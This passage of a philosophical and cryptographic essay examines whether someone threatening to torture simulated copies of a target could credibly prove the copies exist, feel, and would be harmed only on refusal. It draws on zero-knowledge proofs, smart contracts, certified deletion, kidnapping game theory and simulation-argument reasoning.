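A functionalist can reject the starting assumption because identical behavior doesn't guarantee identical organization, as the lookup table shows. Wegloop and Vach allow that there might be other reasons to link an algorithm with particular experiences. One can also keep the assumption and avoid the contradiction by accepting that the run produces two experiences. Wegloop and Vach reply that any physical process, even a shaken box of sand, can be interpreted as many computations. On their view, the world would then be full of experiences, and it would be impossible to simulate a particular one.

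That reply leaves out how the toy scheme works. A number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are two separate pieces of data, and each addition or multiplication acts on both at once. The computer is running two simulations packed into one series of numbers, so two experiences would not be surprising. Each further simulation needs another planned key and larger numbers. An unplanned key gives nonsense, as when a key of 7 decrypts 10 to 3, which isn't a bit. The sand is different because it has no parts that would respond to interference as a simulated brain's parts would. The argument therefore gives a target little reason to dismiss an ordinary simulation, though it shows that behavior alone can't settle which experiences a computer produces.

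### Secrecy or inspection

The more the threatener hides, the harder it is for the target to check for indicators of consciousness. A target who has the code and starting data can look for a workspace, trace the feedback loops, ask a neuroscientist, or talk to the copy. A target who has just a zero-knowledge proof learns only that the hidden data satisfy the conditions in the statement being proved. If the run is encrypted and nobody has the key, even an engineer with access to all of the computer's memory can't check the simulated brain's states for these indicators.

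The threatener could compromise by proving that the program has the indicators of consciousness and hiding everything else. The target should again choose the tests after the threatener has committed to the program, though the threatener could guess many of them from the published theories. The target might also ask how the program responds when someone cuts particular connections. Each answer reveals a little about the program, and there is no agreed way to combine the answers into a verdict.

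Full disclosure would let the target check whether the starting data were empty. They could also run the program on their own computer, so they would hardly need a proof of what it does. But if the copy is conscious, each test run gives it more experiences, some of which may be frightening. The threatener would also give up the secret of how to simulate people, and anyone who obtained the files could make more copies of the target.

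Refusing to disclose the files is some evidence of a bluff, because a bluffer with an empty program has the most to lose from disclosure. The evidence is weak, because a real threatener may also refuse in order to protect the method. Both sides might accept a competent examiner who studies the files in private and reports only on the indicators. This would protect the method, but the examiner would have no better criterion for consciousness than anyone else. On the figures used earlier, a target who puts only 10% of the weight on behavior and computation would stay at 14.5%, however favorable the examiner's report was.

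## Whether harm would follow refusal and stop on compliance

Even if a target accepts that the copies exist, resemble the target and can feel, giving in makes sense only if it changes what happens to the copies. The fifth claim in the letter combines two predictions, that the copies will be harmed if the target refuses and that they won't be if the target complies.

Suppose the threatener harms a copy that refuses with probability r and a copy that complies with probability s. The earlier comparison of losses assumed that r is 1 and s is 0. Without that assumption, giving in is better when q(r − s)H is greater than (1 − q)C, where q is again the chance of being a copy, H is the harm, and C is what the original loses by giving in. The table assumes that q is one half.

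| Threatener | r | s | Giving in is better if H is more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always does as promised | 1 | 0 | C |
| Uses an automatic system that mistakes the answer 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.1 times C |
| Harms refusers only in occasional fits of anger | 0.2 | 0 | 5 times C |
| Never harms anyone | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Harms every copy, whatever the answer | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

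A bluffer who harms nobody and a sadist who harms everybody give the target equally little reason to pay.

### Why harm anyone after a refusal?

A proof of execution covers only a past run, and anything the threatener does next is a new computation. They can prove that the program contains a punishment routine, but not that they will ever start it. They can even prove that they ran it on earlier copies that had refused, which is some evidence about their character but doesn't commit them to running it again.

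Reinhard Selten studied the same difficulty in a 1976 model of kidnapping, which *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) explains and extends. A kidnapper demands a ransom, and the family offers all or part of it. The kidnapper then either takes the money and frees the hostage, or kills the hostage and gets nothing. Killing always leaves him worse off, because it is bad for him even if he is never caught, and if he is caught, the penalty is at least as severe as if he had freed the hostage. A rational kidnapper would therefore free the hostage for any offer, even zero, and a family that knew this would pay nothing.

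Selten kept the threat alive by assuming that the kidnapper may kill irrationally. If the family offers nothing, he does so with probability a. As the offer rises toward the full demand, the probability falls in a straight line to zero. Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies, and k the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, in which case the family gets a paid ransom back. The largest demand that the family will meet in full is then

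a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − k).

With a at 0.25 and k at 0.2, this is a quarter of W. With a at 0.01, it falls to about 1.2% of W, so a kidnapper known for his self-control can demand very little.

A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade, but someone threatening a simulated copy can save its state, torture the copy and still bargain with the saved state. The threatener therefore loses less by doing harm than the kidnapper in Selten's game, but this doesn't give the threatener a reason to do it. Whether the target refuses or complies, switching the machines off afterwards uses the fewest resources.

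A threatener might still carry out the harm to frighten later targets. Those targets would have to hear of it, and a punishment inside a computer leaves no visible victim. The threatener could publish a proof of execution for every punishment to build up a record.

A threatener could also pay for the punishment in advance. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits filed in the hope of a settlement. Paying nonrefundable legal costs early can make the plaintiff's threat to go to trial credible. If a threatener has already bought nonrefundable computing time, punishing a refusal costs them nothing more. But they still have no reason to punish unless they enjoy it or care about their record of carrying out threats.

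### Code that carries out the threat by itself

A threatener who can't be sure of their own resolve could leave the decision to a program. The published code would wait until a deadline for the target's signed answer. It would end the run if the target agreed, and start the punishment if the target refused or didn't answer. An attestation report, if the threatener hasn't forged it, would show that a chip had loaded exactly this code.

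The threatener could still turn off the machine, and doing so after a refusal would save electricity. The program therefore guarantees harm only if the threatener does nothing. That guarantee matters mainly if they have walked away, died or lost access to the machine.

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, are harder to switch off. A network of computers executes each contract and agrees on the result, so no single party can stop or change it, including the person who wrote it. In *The Ring of Gyges*, Juels, Kosba and Shi examined what criminals could do with these contracts. They showed that a contract can guarantee that either a crime and the payment for it both happen or neither does, a property they call commission-fairness.

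It is hard to write a contract that pays only if the buyer gets something of value. In one example, a contract pays for a stolen cryptographic key as soon as someone submits a zero-knowledge proof that they have delivered it. The key's owner can cancel the key, submit a valid proof and collect the reward, leaving the buyer with a worthless key.

A simulated person could hardly run on a ledger, because fees rise with the length of the computation and everything in a contract's memory is public. But a contract can hold money, and Juels and colleagues note that it can make a party who abandons a deal forfeit a deposit. A threatener could lodge a deposit that the contract returns only if the target pays, or if the target refuses and the threatener then proves that the punishment has run. In the worked game from earlier, carrying out the harm cost 1 unit and proving it cost 2, so with any deposit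 above 3 units, punishing a refusal would cost the threatener less than sparing the copies.

The contract could probably check the proof, too. In tests by Juels and colleagues, a proof of a far simpler statement about a key was 288 bytes long, and the contract verified it in about 10 milliseconds.

A contract backed by a deposit is a good answer to doubts about whether harm would follow refusal, because the target can read the contract and see the deposit without trusting the threatener. It works less well against a target who always refuses, since the threatener then loses money whether or not they carry out the threat.

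The contract also needs a way to check whether the target complied. It can verify a payment in the ledger's own currency, but to check whether Dr. Evil has deactivated his battlestation it needs a data feed, a service that signs statements about events in the world. Someone could bribe the people who run the feed, or the feed could fail just before the deadline. If it failed, the contract would have to treat the missing report as either refusal or compliance. If it counted as refusal, Dr. Evil's copies could be tortured even though he had surrendered on time.

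Juels and colleagues also assume that the ledger is always available and always computes correctly. As a countermeasure, they suggest designing ledgers so that an authority, or a large enough group of participants, could remove a criminal contract. They leave open who should have this power and whether users would accept it. If someone had this power, a target could ask them to remove the contract, and once it was removed, the threatener would no longer lose money by showing mercy.

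### Proving that nothing is running

A threatener needs only one trace to prove that a copy has run. Proving that no copy is suffering after the target complies is harder, because a proof about one machine can't rule out a run on another. The threatener would have to account for every computer they could possibly use, including those the target has never heard of. The copy's starting data are also a file, which could be duplicated without detection. Goyal and Raizes (2025) write about stolen data in *Proofs of No Intrusion* that "a perfect copy leaves no evidence".

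Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner can reassure him by confessing to something shameful, which the kidnapper could then use against him. A threatener could similarly back a promise to stop by putting a deposit in a contract that pays anyone who proves that the copy suffered after the target paid. An accomplice might then expose a broken promise. But a trace can't be dated unless someone fed a fresh number into the run, and a threatener acting in secret would leave that out. Anyone who had the file would also have a reason to torture a copy, since they could use the trace to claim the deposit.

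#### Erasing one device

Computer scientists have ways to prove that a small device has wiped its memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) analyzes several protocols for this. In the simplest, the verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that stores all of it has no room for anything else. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and times the replies, as in a proof of replication.

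A device could cheat by passing the questions to another computer. Most earlier designs therefore required isolating the device, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that communication with the other computer is slow, so that its answers arrive too late. A threatener could avoid this delay by putting the second computer right next to the first.

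Size is another obstacle. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols took several seconds on slow devices. For some protocols, the guarantee covers only part of the memory. With 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed questions and a one-in-a-thousand chance of successful cheating, it covers 90%. A simulated brain with one byte for each of a hundred trillion synapses would need more than two hundred million times the memory of the largest device tested.

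Even a perfect erasure protocol would prove only that one machine had been erased, while the target needs to know that no copy survives anywhere. A threatener could move the file to another disk, erase the first machine and send a valid proof. These protocols exist to remove malware from cheap devices such as sensors, whose owners don't mind if the same malware survives on somebody else's computer.

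#### Deleting quantum data

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use the fact that quantum states can't be copied to let the recipient of an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading it. They compare this to returning a locked safe. If you never had the key while you had the safe, you will never see the contents once you hand it back. With an ordinary encrypted file, you could keep a copy and wait for the key.

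A simplified version uses four qubits, quantum systems that here carry one bit each. A qubit can carry its bit in either of two ways, and reading it in the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit. Alice writes 1 and 0 into qubits 1 and 3 in the first way, and 0 and 1 into qubits 2 and 4 in the second way. To send the message 1, she adds it to the bits in qubits 1 and 3, which makes 2, and sends Bob an encrypted note that the total is even. Bob doesn't know which qubits carry their bits in which way.

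To delete the message, Bob reads all four qubits in the second way and reports the results. Qubits 2 and 4 give 0 and 1, as Alice expects. The bits in qubits 1 and 3 are gone, so even someone who later decrypts the note can't recover the message. If Bob had read all four in the first way to keep the message recoverable, qubits 2 and 4 would have given random bits, and he would have had a one in four chance of passing Alice's check. With a hundred check qubits instead of two, his chance would be less than one in 10^30.

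Alice must keep the key secret until she has received Bob's certificate. If he had the key earlier, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid certificate. A threatener's promise can't meet this condition, because the threatener made the copy and has had the data in readable form all along.

Certified deletion could help someone who encrypts their own brain scan before giving it to a storage company. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) notes that the encrypted data are quantum states in the existing schemes that use a secret key, so the company would need a vast quantum memory. Goyal and Raizes designed a test that would let the customer use an ordinary computer to check, as often as they liked and without damaging the data, that nobody had stolen the scan.

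Programs are harder to delete than messages, because the recipient has to be able to run them first. *Software with Certified Deletion*, by Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, gives quantum methods for this too. In one, the customer runs the program with the seller's help, and security depends on a mathematical problem, learning with errors, being hard even for quantum computers. In the other, the customer runs the program alone, but the method needs a quantum-safe form of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. Both methods assure a seller that a customer no longer has the program, but the seller keeps the original. In the threat, the threatener is in the seller's position.

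A deletion certificate also rules out only what its definition covers. Cakan, Goyal and Raizes point out in *How to Delete Without a Trace* that in all earlier schemes for deleting a digital signature, a user could delete the signature and still keep irrefutable evidence that it had existed.

A threatener's promise would be more convincing if they had never held the data themselves. For example, a hospital's scanner might send the scan straight into protected hardware, where code would erase it on payment. But the target could no longer trust a hospital that took part in this.

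### What a hostage's family can learn

Families of kidnapped people usually ask for proof of life. CREST's *Proof of life or death* describes a study of 51 videos of 62 hostages kidnapped by terrorist groups in cases from 2003 to 2017. Such a video shows that the hostage was alive at the time of filming, but not what the captors will do. Some details were associated with a bad outcome. For example, about 14% of the sample showed hostages on their knees, and the captors killed all of them. But these were only a few cases, and most of the groups in the study made their demands to governments, not families.

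Proof of life is easy to fake. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns of criminals who alter photos from social media and demand a ransom for someone they have not kidnapped. Some send the photos in timed messages, so that the family has little time to notice a missing scar or tattoo. The FBI advises families to agree on a code word and to try to contact the person before paying. A proof of execution is harder to fake, but like proof of life, it does not show that harm would follow refusal or stop on compliance.

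Yet families who pay usually get the hostage back. According to The New York Review of Books, around 90% of kidnappings end with the hostage's safe return, usually after a ransom. In *Kidnap*, an article for SIOE, Anja Shortland, who studies the ransom trade, asks how anyone can make a deal with kidnappers who may keep both the money and the hostage. In The International Risk Podcast's *Episode 53*, she remarked that pirates release people once someone pays, even though very little can compel them to.

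So the second conditional, that harm would stop on compliance, can hold without proof. Kidnappers who release hostages after being paid probably do so because they want the next family to pay too, and that family can find out whether the last hostage came home. But nobody else can see whether a threatener has spared the simulated copies, so keeping or breaking a promise to spare them doesn't affect the threatener's reputation.

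A kidnapper loses his hold over a family when he frees the hostage. The New York Review of Books recounts the case of Thomas Hargrove, a scientist whom Colombian rebels held for eleven months and released after his family had paid twice. Someone who threatens to harm simulated copies could keep the file after being paid and demand more. Continuing to harm the copies after payment brings no gain in itself, but the prospect of another payment could be a motive.

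### Whether the input hurts

Suppose the threatener runs the punishment and proves it. The proof can show that the program received a certain input, such as the signals burned skin would send to the brain, but not necessarily that the input hurt. That depends on valence, which is whether an experience is good or bad for the one who has it. Some patients on morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. A simulated brain with a similar change could receive the same signals without suffering much.

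The names and numbers in the code don't settle the question either. Suppose a simple program scores two options at −10 and −2 and picks the second. If a programmer adds 20 to every score, the options score 10 and 18, and the program still picks the second. Its choices are the same in both versions, so a proof about those choices can't show whether it was choosing between two pains or two pleasures.

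If the copy is faithful and conscious, the target can infer that what would hurt them would hurt the copy too. They then have little further reason to doubt that the punishment would feel bad, provided the copy stays faithful while it is punished. But the threatener might run an accurate simulation until it refuses, then replace it with a program that screams but feels nothing. If the contract checked only the input and the screams, the threatener could still recover the deposit, and a squeamish threatener would have good reason to make the switch.

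A promise of good treatment raises the same problem. The code might place a compliant copy in a pleasant garden, but the proof wouldn't show whether the copy enjoyed it, or still enjoyed it after a year alone there.

### Protecting a simulated person from the operator

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how cryptography could protect simulated people from whoever runs them. He proposes joining a person's program to a virtual home where the person controls what they see, hear and feel, decides whether to listen to messages from outside, and can pause themselves for as long as they like. Indistinguishability obfuscation then scrambles the person and the home together, so that an operator can run the result but can't read or alter it.

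The scrambled program contains a secret key. At each step it checks the signature on the person's stored state, decrypts the state, computes the next one, then encrypts and signs the result. If an operator edited the stored state to cause pain, it would fail the check. The operator could still send the person messages, but the person could ignore them.

Christiano puts the slowdown with current methods closer to a factor of 10 billion than a factor of 10. He wouldn't be surprised if better techniques eventually reduced it to a factor of 2, though he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible.

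Some abuse would remain possible. The operator could end the run, return the person to an earlier state, or start many copies from one snapshot. They could try a billion messages on the same snapshot until one persuaded the person to hand over their own code. Cryptography alone can't prevent this on an ordinary computer. Christiano therefore suggests adding either a small trusted chip that signs and numbers each input, so that nobody can repeat a step, or a quantum device with a secret that nobody can copy.

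A threatener who wanted to back up a promise could move the copies into such homes after the target complies, and prove it. But Christiano's plan also involves destroying any unprotected copies, which he writes only will "hopefully" happen, and the threatener would still have the original file.

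## Whether someone who may be simulated can trust the check

The target checks a proof on their own computer. But the threat is meant to make the target wonder whether they are a copy. If they are, their computer, the coins they toss and the screen that shows the result are all part of the threatener's program.

The check is sound only if the prover can't foresee the verifier's random challenges and nobody else can alter the verifier's calculations. The earlier sum modulo 97, in which a cheat claims 17 instead of 16, shows what happens when a challenge is predictable. Suppose the cheat knows that the copy's laptop will draw 5 as its first challenge. The honest expression, 4X + 6, equals 26 at X = 5. The cheat sends 47X + 82 instead. Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 17, and its value at 5 is also 26. From then on the cheat can answer honestly, and the false claim passes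 every check.

A threatener could do this to a copy by reading the simulated laptop's memory before sending each message. Even more easily, the threatener could skip the mathematics and make the screen display "valid".

### The forger in the definition of zero knowledge

Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a forger of this kind, which they call a simulator, though it imitates conversations and not people. Ilango, in *Gödel in Cryptography*, describes it as an efficient algorithm that the verifier could use to reproduce any conversation with the prover without the prover's help. The conversation therefore can't teach the verifier anything.

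A proof would not be sound if a simulator could fool a real verifier, so the definition allows the simulator powers that a real prover lacks, such as rewinding. In the warhead inspection described earlier, a host with a dummy passes each round only half the time. A simulator playing the host guesses which detector array the inspector will use on the template and loads the arrays to match. After a wrong guess, it returns the inspector to the moment before the choice and tries again. Even if the inspector chooses afresh each time, passing five rounds takes only ten attempts on average, and the inspector remembers only the five successes.

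The simulator's other power is to choose the setup. When a prover sends a zero-knowledge proof as a single message, the two sides often rely on a shared random string that they trust someone to have drawn fairly. A simulator draws the string itself, along with a secret that lets it produce convincing proofs without the hidden data.

The definition requires the simulator to produce convincing conversations only for true statements. But if its conversations looked wrong whenever the statement was false, running it would be a quick way to tell true statements from false ones. There is usually no quick way to do this for the statements people want to prove in zero knowledge, so the simulator has to produce convincing conversations for false statements too.

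None of this is a problem for an ordinary verifier, because nobody can rewind them. But a threatener who is running a copy of the verifier can save the copy's state, including its laptop, and restore it at will.

### Verifiers that an attacker can reset

Rewinding is a practical problem for small devices. Someone who holds a smart card can cut its power and restart it from the same state, with the same random numbers. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) showed in *Resettable zero-knowledge* that a verifier who does this to the prover can break every zero-knowledge proof then known. The attacker can recover the hidden data the same way the extractor does in the definition of knowledge soundness. Canetti and colleagues also constructed proofs that reveal nothing even to an attacker who resets the prover many times. These would protect a threatener's secrets, but they don't protect the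 target from a false proof.

*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) covers the reverse case, in which the prover can reset the verifier. A cheat can fool a naive verifier by watching the laptop draw 5, restarting it so that it draws 5 again, and sending 47X + 82. The verifier can prevent this by computing each challenge from a secret key and all the messages received so far. Repeating a message then produces the same challenge, while changing it produces a new one that the cheat can't predict. Restarting gives the cheat only more guesses, which are useless when the field is large enough.

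Barak and colleagues proved that if collision-resistant hash functions (the kind Merkle trees need) exist, such protocols can also be zero-knowledge for any statement with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The protocols are "arguments", meaning they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. If the prover has unlimited power, a protocol can be both resettably sound and zero-knowledge only for statements that a fairly small circuit could decide without any proof.

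With resettable soundness, the simulator can't rely on rewinding alone to deceive the verifier, because a cheating prover who can reset the verifier could then do the same. Barak and colleagues therefore used a simulator that also works from the verifier's program. Their protocols protect a verifier that an attacker can restart but can't look inside, such as a well-made smart card. A threatener who runs a copy has the laptop's whole program, including the secret key, and so has everything the simulator needs to deceive the copy. In *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues studied how to protect both parties against resets, but this wouldn't help a copy either.

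A proof that doesn't depend on random challenges would do somewhat better. Ilango points out that a perfectly sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a false statement, stays sound even if all its random numbers are zero, so the threatener gains nothing by rigging them. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs can't be both perfectly sound and useful for hard statements, so Ilango relaxes the definition. He requires only that a chosen logical system have no short proof that a simulator doesn't exist, rather than requiring that one exist. Under several unproven assumptions, this allows perfectly sound proofs in a single message, with no shared random string to trust.

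But the copy still has to check the proof on the threatener's laptop. A copy that distrusted the laptop could try doing the arithmetic by hand, but the threatener can alter its thoughts too. A threatener who wanted a faithful copy would tamper with the laptop instead, because changing the copy's thoughts might make it a worse model of the target.

### Quantum cryptography inside a simulation

*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) concludes that quantum cryptography would give simulated people no protection from the operators if the simulation runs flawlessly on a classical computer. Nobody can duplicate an unknown physical quantum state, but simulated quantum states are ordinary data, which the operators can copy without anyone noticing. Distance doesn't help either, because the operators can pause the run while they move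 information between places that are far apart inside it.

A simulation on a quantum computer is harder to spy on. If the operators measured parts of it at random, the people inside might detect the disturbance as unexplained noise in sensitive experiments. But Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that human thought is almost certainly classical. They cite an estimate that quantum superpositions in the brain last at most about 10^-13 seconds, while the fastest processes in neurons take more than 10^-7 seconds. The operators could therefore read people's thoughts by measuring a tiny part of the simulation, learn which experiments they were planning, and leave those undisturbed.

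Suppose a simulated scientist, Alice, tries to hide information in an encrypted quantum computer. The operator pauses the run, takes the quantum data on its way into her device, and sends it through a different circuit that leaves out the encryption. The operator can also swap her keys and data for others. Better encryption wouldn't stop this, because the attack bypasses the encryption instead of breaking it. The same attack works on a copy that draws its challenges from a quantum device. The threatener may be unable to predict the number the device produces, but can discard it and give the laptop another.

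A copy could look for errors in the simulation instead. Objects in video games sometimes pass through each other, for example, as Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention. But a threatener who saw the copy notice an error could return the copy to an earlier state and correct the error.

The copy also can't rule out being simulated by arguing that no computer could be powerful enough, because everything it knows about computers comes from inside the simulation. Aaronson writes in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that even if our physics turned out to be uncomputable, a larger universe with equally uncomputable physics could still be simulating ours.

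### What a valid result shows inside and outside

Suppose the laptop reports that the proof is valid. If the target is outside the simulation, the proof's soundness guarantees that the program ran. If the target is inside, the report can't be trusted, but somebody must be running a simulation of the target. Either way, the target has reason to believe that a simulation exists, provided that the program in the proof is a faithful and conscious model.

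The rest of the threatener's story is less well supported. In a simplified example, suppose the threatener claims to be running one copy of the target on a stated program, which would certainly produce a faithful and conscious copy. The target thinks it is also possible that someone is running a copy on a different program, with different rules about whom to harm. In each case where a copy exists, the target is equally likely to be the original or the copy.

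| Where the target might be | Chance before the check | What the laptop would report | Chance after it reports "valid" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside, with no copy anywhere | 96% | Invalid | 0% |
| Outside, with a copy on the stated program | 1% | Valid | 33% |
| Inside the stated program | 1% | Valid | 33% |
| Outside, with a copy on a different program | 1% | Invalid | 0% |
| Inside a different program | 1% | Valid, because the threatener arranges it | 33% |

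The check raises the chance that a copy exists from 4% to 100%, but it raises the chance that the stated program is running only from 2% to 67%. If the target is inside, the two programs are still equally likely because the check can't distinguish between them. The target must therefore rely on their earlier estimate of how common such deceptions are. If each of the last two rows had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, the stated program would have ended up at over 99%.

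This uncertainty matters most for the threatened harm, because only a copy can suffer it. A target outside the simulation can read a contract, see the threatener's deposit, and conclude that compliance will probably spare the copies. But a copy sees the contract on a screen that the threatener controls, so the real contract might be different or might not exist.

An invalid result would be more informative. In the example, it would show that the target is outside the simulation, since anyone who controlled the laptop would have made the proof pass. A real threatener might let the check fail for some copies, perhaps to match an original who had received a bad proof, but a failure would still usually be evidence that the target is the original.

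#### A number that only outsiders can trust

The number of copies is similarly hard to trust. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, imagines you are told that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, but that only people without it are reliably told the true figure. If you carry it, the figure could be anything, so Birch sees no compelling reason to be at least 60% confident that you are a carrier. A target who reads that there are a million copies is in a similar position, because the number is reliable only if the target is outside the simulation.

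*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) shows that evidence of this kind can still count. Suppose that, if you are outside, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like you and a 10% chance that there are a hundred for every real one. Being outside without simulations is then nine times as likely as being outside with them. Being inside one of these simulations is a hundred times as likely as being outside with them, on the usual assumption that you are equally likely to be any of the people like you in the same world. The odds that you are simulated are therefore at least 100 to 10, or ten to one. They could be higher because your evidence about the outside may not cover every simulation, such as the different program in the table.

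The target has to estimate that 10% assuming they are outside the simulations. Someone who doesn't consider a world more likely because it contains more observers might start with a 10% chance that the hundred simulations exist. For them, being outside would be strong evidence against the simulations existing, and would lower that chance to about 0.1%. Thomas's calculation then gives them about a 10% chance of being simulated, which agrees with the rule that ignores numbers.

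### Copies that had not read the proof

Thomas also argues that discovering a laboratory full of simulations needn't make it more likely that you are simulated. Suppose the real world runs a hundred simulated worlds, and each of those runs a hundred more. About 99% of all the worlds then contain no simulations, so finding simulations in yours suggests that it is not a typical simulated world. Thomas notes that the case may be more complicated if the simulations contain duplicates of you, as in Elga's story.

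A cryptographic proof complicates the question further because it covers a run that ended before the proof existed. No copy in that run had read the proof, though the copies may have read the same letter as the target. There seems to be no published analysis of this delay, so the reasoning that follows is more tentative than the cryptography.

Before opening the proof, the target might be one of the simulated copies. If the proven run ended before its copies could read the proof, a target who has read it can conclude that they aren't one of those copies. A valid proof could therefore remove the doubt it was meant to create.

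The threatener can restore the doubt by continuing to run the copies and showing them the proof. But the proof doesn't cover this continuation, so the target has only the threatener's claim that the copies were continued. A second proof could cover it, but the copies it covers would have read only the first proof. Sending more proofs doesn't help, because someone who has read the latest proof has always read one more than any copy it covers.

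Continuing a single copy for another ten minutes would take at most about a seventieth of the computing that the proof took. Suppose a target thinks that, if they are outside the simulation, there is a 50% chance that the threatener continued one copy and showed it the proof. By Thomas's reasoning, the chance that the target is that copy is then at least one in three.

#### A fake check inside the run

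The threatener can't put the finished proof into the run it covers, because the proof contains a fingerprint of the whole trace, and the trace would have to contain the proof. But during the run, the threatener can make the copy's laptop report that a fake proof is valid, then prove to the target that the run contained this scene. The original would have checked a real proof and the copy a fake one, but the two experiences could be nearly the same. The fingerprints on their screens would differ, but neither could tell from the digits whether they were the original or the copy.

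The copy must also remember waiting for the proof. At an overhead of 70 times, proving ten simulated minutes takes nearly 12 hours, and a copy that has lived for only ten minutes after the request would not remember those hours. Simulating a longer wait makes the proof take longer too. If the threatener starts the simulation when the target asks for the proof, and uses the same machines to run the simulation and produce the proof, the copy can live through the whole wait only if the simulation runs at least 71 times as fast as real time. At an overhead of a thousand, the minimum is 1,001 times. Using more machines for the proof would lower these minimums.

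A threatener could instead give the copy invented memories of the wait, but would have to guess how the target spent it. Guessing would be easier if the target were Dr. Evil, alone in a battlestation, than if it were someone who had spent the day reading the news and talking to friends.

#### Signed messages during the run

Attested hardware leaves a smaller gap because it can produce evidence while the copies are still running. In the arrangement described earlier, the program signs a progress message every second. It could send each message to the target and also show it to the copies. When the target reads message 600, the copies have read message 599, so the target is ahead by about a second instead of hours or days.

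The published code can also require the program to show the copies every new message. A genuine attestation report shows that the chip loaded this code, so the target can expect the copies to see message 600 too, unless somebody stops the machine. A proof of a past run gives the target no reason to expect that the copies will see any later message.

The copies have to run at the same speed as the target, however. If the simulation runs at half speed, the copies will have lived through only five minutes when the target has lived through ten, and they will have read a different number of messages than the target has. The target also has to trust that nobody has stolen the program's signing key.
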